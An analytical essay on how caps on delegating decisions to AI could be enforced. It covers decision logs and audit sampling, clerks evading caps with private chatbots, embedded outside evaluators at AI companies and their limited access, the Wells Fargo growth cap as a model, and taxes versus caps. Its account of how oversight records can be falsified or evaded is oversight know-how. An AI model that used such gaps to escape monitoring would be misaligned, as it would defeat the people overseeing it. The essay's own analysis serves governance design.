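A cap on delegation needs someone who can see the decisions and someone with the power to stop them. Both are easiest to arrange inside one organisation, where a single set of records covers everything. Across a sector, a regulator needs access to competing firms' records. Across an economy, inspectors can't visit every employer, so governments would have to work through taxes, AI suppliers, or treaties.

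### One office and its records

Suppose a ministry limits AI to 40% of the benefits office's decisions and appoints an outside auditor. For every decision, the office's software would log the case number, the AI version, the name of any reviewer, how long the reviewer had the file open and when the decision took effect. The auditor should get a copy every night, so that the office can't rewrite old entries once the total comes out too high. The auditor can also check for missing entries by matching the log against the letters that applicants received.

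False entries are harder to find. If 2% of entries record a human review that never happened, an auditor who can recognise a false entry on inspection has a 95% chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 150. If only 0.1% are false, the chance is 14%, but so few false entries hardly matter to a 40% cap.

An agent identifier, a label naming the organisation responsible for an AI agent, would help when agents act across several systems. An agent that starts 50 others would pass its label on to them. AI companies can't reliably link the separate requests of a customer's agent today, and a shared label would let them. The label wouldn't show whether a person reviewed anything, and it would work only where the receiving system rejects unlabelled agents, as a bank could for payments. Identifiers also need a standard that many companies accept, whereas an office can start a decision log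 on its own.

Neither record covers a clerk who pastes a case into a chatbot on a private phone and copies out the answer. If clerks handle 600 of the office's 1,000 daily cases and let chatbots settle a quarter of them, AI really makes 55% of the decisions. The cap makes this tempting, because a clerk with too many cases can no longer pass them to the office's own AI. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78% of people who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. This suggests that private tools were common before there was any cap to evade, though it doesn't show how many people broke a rule or let the AI decide.

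The office could also pay a contractor not covered by the cap to decide 300 cases a day with AI. This is easier to prevent, because the ministry can count every decision issued in the office's name, whoever makes it.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Of all sectors, frontier AI development has gone furthest towards outside inspection of its use of AI, though the inspectors have little power. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Access during development matters because tests of a finished model come too late for some problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of the attack on Hugging Face, which arose long before outsiders usually test a model.

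By October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms. Two of the four organisations have published their own accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

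| Evaluator | What it can see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, with access much like an employee's | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and some researchers | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or other evidence establishes it |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks from early December) | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts | Can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
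| METR at OpenAI (planned) | Samples and monitoring records from the largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers that run only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's chief executive promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, objecting that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

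The missing messages would matter a great deal for a cap on delegation. An official record may show that a person approved each of the changes to the code, but messages between colleagues about whether anyone still reads the code would be better evidence of how carefully that person reviewed them.

The terms for publishing have improved, at least at Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that gave them access only to the company's internal report and let Anthropic veto publication, although it didn't. For the November assessment of Anthropic's pace, the company could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted parts. A verdict on a cap could still be useful after heavy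 redaction, since "AI's share was below 50%" reveals very little to competitors.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks talk of auditing is premature because AI companies don't yet make standard claims about risk that anyone could check. A numerical cap would provide one such claim, as long as the company and the auditor agreed beforehand on what counts as a review.

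A harder problem is what the evaluator can do about a breach. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR isn't one, because it has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially, but this doesn't address social ties or authority. The comparison with banks is misleading here because a bank supervisor works for an agency that can order the bank to stop, whereas METR can publish an unfavourable finding but can't give such an order.

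### The auditors due by 31 December

The White House accord of September 2026 extends outside checks to six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord originally had no dates, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company has now agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due a month later, when the companies also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

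The auditors have no deadline, and none of the dated commitments concerns how much work the companies delegate to AI. Hiring an auditor also doesn't guarantee any particular level of access, as the differences between OpenAI's four agreements show. The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". That could change, since the White House is considering giving the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

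### The cap on Wells Fargo

A regulator with legal power over a company can cap its size until it meets the regulator's conditions. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond the total assets it held at the end of 2017. The bank had opened sham accounts in customers' names and charged hundreds of thousands of borrowers for car insurance they didn't need. In *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the Federal Reserve blamed a strategy that put growth ahead of managing risk. Wells Fargo could keep taking deposits and making loans, but four of its directors had to leave.

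*Fed puts brakes on Wells Fargo* (Kerber, 2018) reports that the limit was $1.95 trillion. It applied to the daily average over two quarters. The bank's chief executive, quoted by Mattila, said this left some room for temporary swings. For example, the bank could hold $2.05 trillion in one quarter if it held $1.85 trillion in the next. A similar average would let the benefits office cope with a bad week without exceeding its cap.

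A fixed limit costs a bank more each year in a growing economy. Wells Fargo expected its cap to reduce its 2018 profit by up to $400 million, less than 2% of its 2017 profit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed caps growth at Wells Fargo over sham accounts, other consumer abuses* (2018). If the bank would otherwise have grown by 4% a year, it would have had about $620 billion more in assets after seven years. At its 2017 ratio of profit to assets, those assets would have earned about $7 billion a year. That estimate is probably too high, because a bank that can't grow drops its least profitable business first.

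To get the cap lifted, Wells Fargo had to write plans for better governance and risk management, carry them out, and pass a review by an outside expert acceptable to the regulator. That review was originally due by September 2018, but the Federal Reserve's *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order Issued Upon Consent* is dated 30 May 2025. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026) reports that the rest of the 2018 order, which included a second outside review, stayed in force until March 2026. regreport.info's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025) quotes a statement by Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, crediting the bank's management, its board and strict supervision. The cap's own contribution is hard to judge because no similar bank went through the same reforms without one.

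The same design would suit a hospital or bank whose reviewers fail a test. The regulator would freeze AI's share of decisions, allow existing uses to continue, and lift the freeze once an outside expert confirms that reviewers are catching planted errors again. The regulator wouldn't need to know what share is safe in general, but it would need audited figures, which banks have for assets but not for AI decisions.

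A hospital with a cap on delegation could choose which decisions to give to AI, just as Wells Fargo could choose which assets to keep under its cap. The hospital might stop using AI for appointment reminders to make room for diagnoses, which is another reason to cap major decisions separately.

### Freezes, fines and trading

Freezing delegation at the limit is simple, but people must then decide the cases that AI no longer may. If the office has no spare staff, applicants wait longer. Software should therefore warn managers well before the limit and automatically route any cases over it to people.

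Unlike a freeze, a fine of predictable size can let a company pay to exceed the cap. Suppose another point of delegation saves a bank $3 million a year and the fine for exceeding the cap by a point is $2 million. The bank will pay the fine, and the cap will act as a tax. For the cap to hold, the fine has to exceed the gain or rise with each repeated breach. Companies should also be liable for harm, on top of any fine. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that complying with AI rules shouldn't protect a company from claims for harm it carelessly causes.

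Regulators could also let organisations buy part of one another's allowance. Two hospitals of equal size, each capped at 40%, could agree that one goes to 60% and the other to 20%. This keeps the total the same and puts AI where it is most useful. Trading would be acceptable if the harm depended on the national total, but it would defeat the purpose of a cap meant to keep each hospital able to work without AI.

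### Why competitors can't simply agree

AI companies could in principle agree on a waiting period or a ceiling, but American antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. A safety motive is a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Customers might complain that a joint delay kept better AI models from them. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support.

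A company can still slow down alone, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait, and companies can jointly ask for a law that binds them all. Congress could also exempt a specific safety agreement. The exemption should be narrow, because an agreement to delay new models could easily become an agreement to keep prices high or exclude new competitors.

Antitrust law already makes an exception for labour agreements, and largely leaves them alone even when competing employers bargain jointly with a union. In February 2025, after a three-day strike the previous October, dockworkers at container ports on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified a contract that runs until September 2030. The contract bars equipment that works without any human involvement and allows partly automated cranes only with protections for union jobs.

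Dockworkers can see a new crane on the day it arrives and have every reason to report it, so this rule needs less outside enforcement. Clerks would notice a new AI tool just as quickly. But the contract restricts a type of machine and doesn't specify what share of decisions people must make. A port might comply by having one person watch several cranes with little control over any of them. A union may also accept more automation in return for higher pay, which compensates its members but doesn't preserve anyone's ability to run the port by hand. Most of the management and office work that AI could take over is done by people without a union.

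### A tax instead of a cap

Across a whole economy, a tax on automation might be easier to run than millions of separate caps. The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two approaches in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A cap fixes the quantity but leaves the cost uncertain, and a tax does the reverse. Either could produce the same result if the regulator knew everything, but the choice matters when the regulator misjudges how much firms gain from the activity.

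Applied to delegation, suppose that each further point is worth c less to firms than the one before and does b more harm to society. The regulator sets a cap or a tax to reach the best expected level, but the gain per point turns out to be θ higher than expected. Under the tax, firms delegate θ/c points more than planned. Under the cap they delegate no more. The best response would have been θ/(b + c). If θ is zero on average and has variance σ², the average advantage of the tax over the cap is

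σ²(c − b) / (2c²).

The cap is better than the tax when b is larger than c, meaning that harm rises steeply. With b = 4, c = 1 and θ = 10, firms under the tax delegate 10 points more than planned. The best increase would have been 2 points, so the tax misses by 8 and the cap, which allows no increase, misses by 2. With b = 1 and c = 4, the best increase is still 2 points, but the tax adds 2.5 and misses by 0.5, while the cap again misses by 2.

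Where there might be a point of no return, this favours a cap only if somebody knows roughly where that point is. If it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 40% and 90%, each further percentage point of delegation in that range adds 2 percentage points of risk. Expected harm then rises evenly, so b is zero and the tax is better. An office that has run a drill knows roughly where its limit lies, and should have a cap. Lost income across an economy grows more smoothly, so the temporary tax of Lehr and Restrepo fits Weitzman's argument well.

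Weitzman's comparison assumes that the regulator can put a price on the harm, which nobody can do for a permanent loss of human influence. A tax would also need a measurable base. Spending on AI is easier to measure than delegated decisions, but a tax on spending would not distinguish a draft that somebody checks from a refusal issued without human review. A government that came to depend on the revenue would also have a reason to want more delegation.

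### Open models and other countries

If a government enforced a cap on delegation through the companies that run AI models, firms could avoid it by running open-weight models on their own computers, where no AI company would see the use. Applying the cap to the decisions made by AI would prevent this. A decision to refuse someone a benefit, for example, would count toward the cap whether the model ran on Anthropic's servers or the firm's own. However, inspectors would then have to visit the organization using the AI instead of asking the supplier.

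Work can also move abroad. An insurer could send its claims to a country with no cap, but its home government can still count every decision about a resident. It can't do the same for a foreign manufacturer that runs its factories with AI and sells cheaper goods. Whether a cap still helps depends on how much moves and how much worse it is elsewhere. If a fraction f of the prevented delegation reappears outside the cap, and each decision there does m times as much harm, the cap reduces total harm only if

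f × m < 1.

If uncapped firms do three times as much harm per decision, a cap increases total harm when more than a third of the decisions it blocks move to those firms. Leakage from Australia's mortgage cap was modest. AI services could move to uncapped firms faster than mortgage lending did, since they need no branches and customers may not notice the change.

A group of countries could apply one cap together, but each would have to trust the others' figures. Amodei's plan includes coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as verification allows. As a small first step, the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but it doesn't reveal how much either country delegates. A country can also leave an agreement when it is about to face a penalty, as Canada did with the Kyoto Protocol. Within the United States, Amodei wants federal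 law to set a minimum and still allow most stricter state rules. States could then experiment, but firms could move to states with looser rules.

### Suspending a cap in an emergency

The Federal Reserve had to loosen the Wells Fargo cap during the pandemic. On 27 March 2020 Congress created emergency loans for small businesses, and a bank at its limit could make few of them. Twelve days later, the Federal Reserve's *Amendment of Consent Order* let Wells Fargo exclude those loans from the cap. The bank had to give its fees from them to the Treasury or to a non-profit organisation supporting small businesses, so it had little reason to abuse the exception. Wells Fargo could also exclude loans made under the Federal Reserve's Main Street programme for small and medium-sized businesses, once it had agreed in writing with the Federal Reserve how much of the gain it would give up. All its other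 assets stayed under the cap. The amendment had no end date, but the excluded loans would leave the bank's books as they were repaid by borrowers or forgiven by the government.

Delegation needs more care because an emergency arrangement doesn't reverse itself. Suppose a recession triples the benefits office's applications from 1,000 to 3,000 a day. Its staff normally decide 600 a day and can manage 900 for a few weeks. If AI can decide at most 40% of cases, the office can decide only 1,500 a day, and half the applicants join a queue. Without the cap, AI could decide the 2,100 applications that staff can't, or 70% of the total.

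The ministry should decide whether to suspend the cap in an emergency, since the office would benefit from calling every busy month an emergency. It could copy the Federal Reserve's narrow exception by letting AI approve payments above the cap but not refuse them. The suspension should end after a fixed period, such as 60 days, unless the ministry renews it in public. Settling these terms in advance would avoid a hasty change like the one Japan made to its emergency dose limit at Fukushima.

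Restoring the cap also requires correcting the records. If the emergency reading of 70% stays, a limit of 5 points in any 12 months would let the office go to 75% a year later. The auditor should replace the emergency readings with the last normal one, 40%, and keep the real figures separately.
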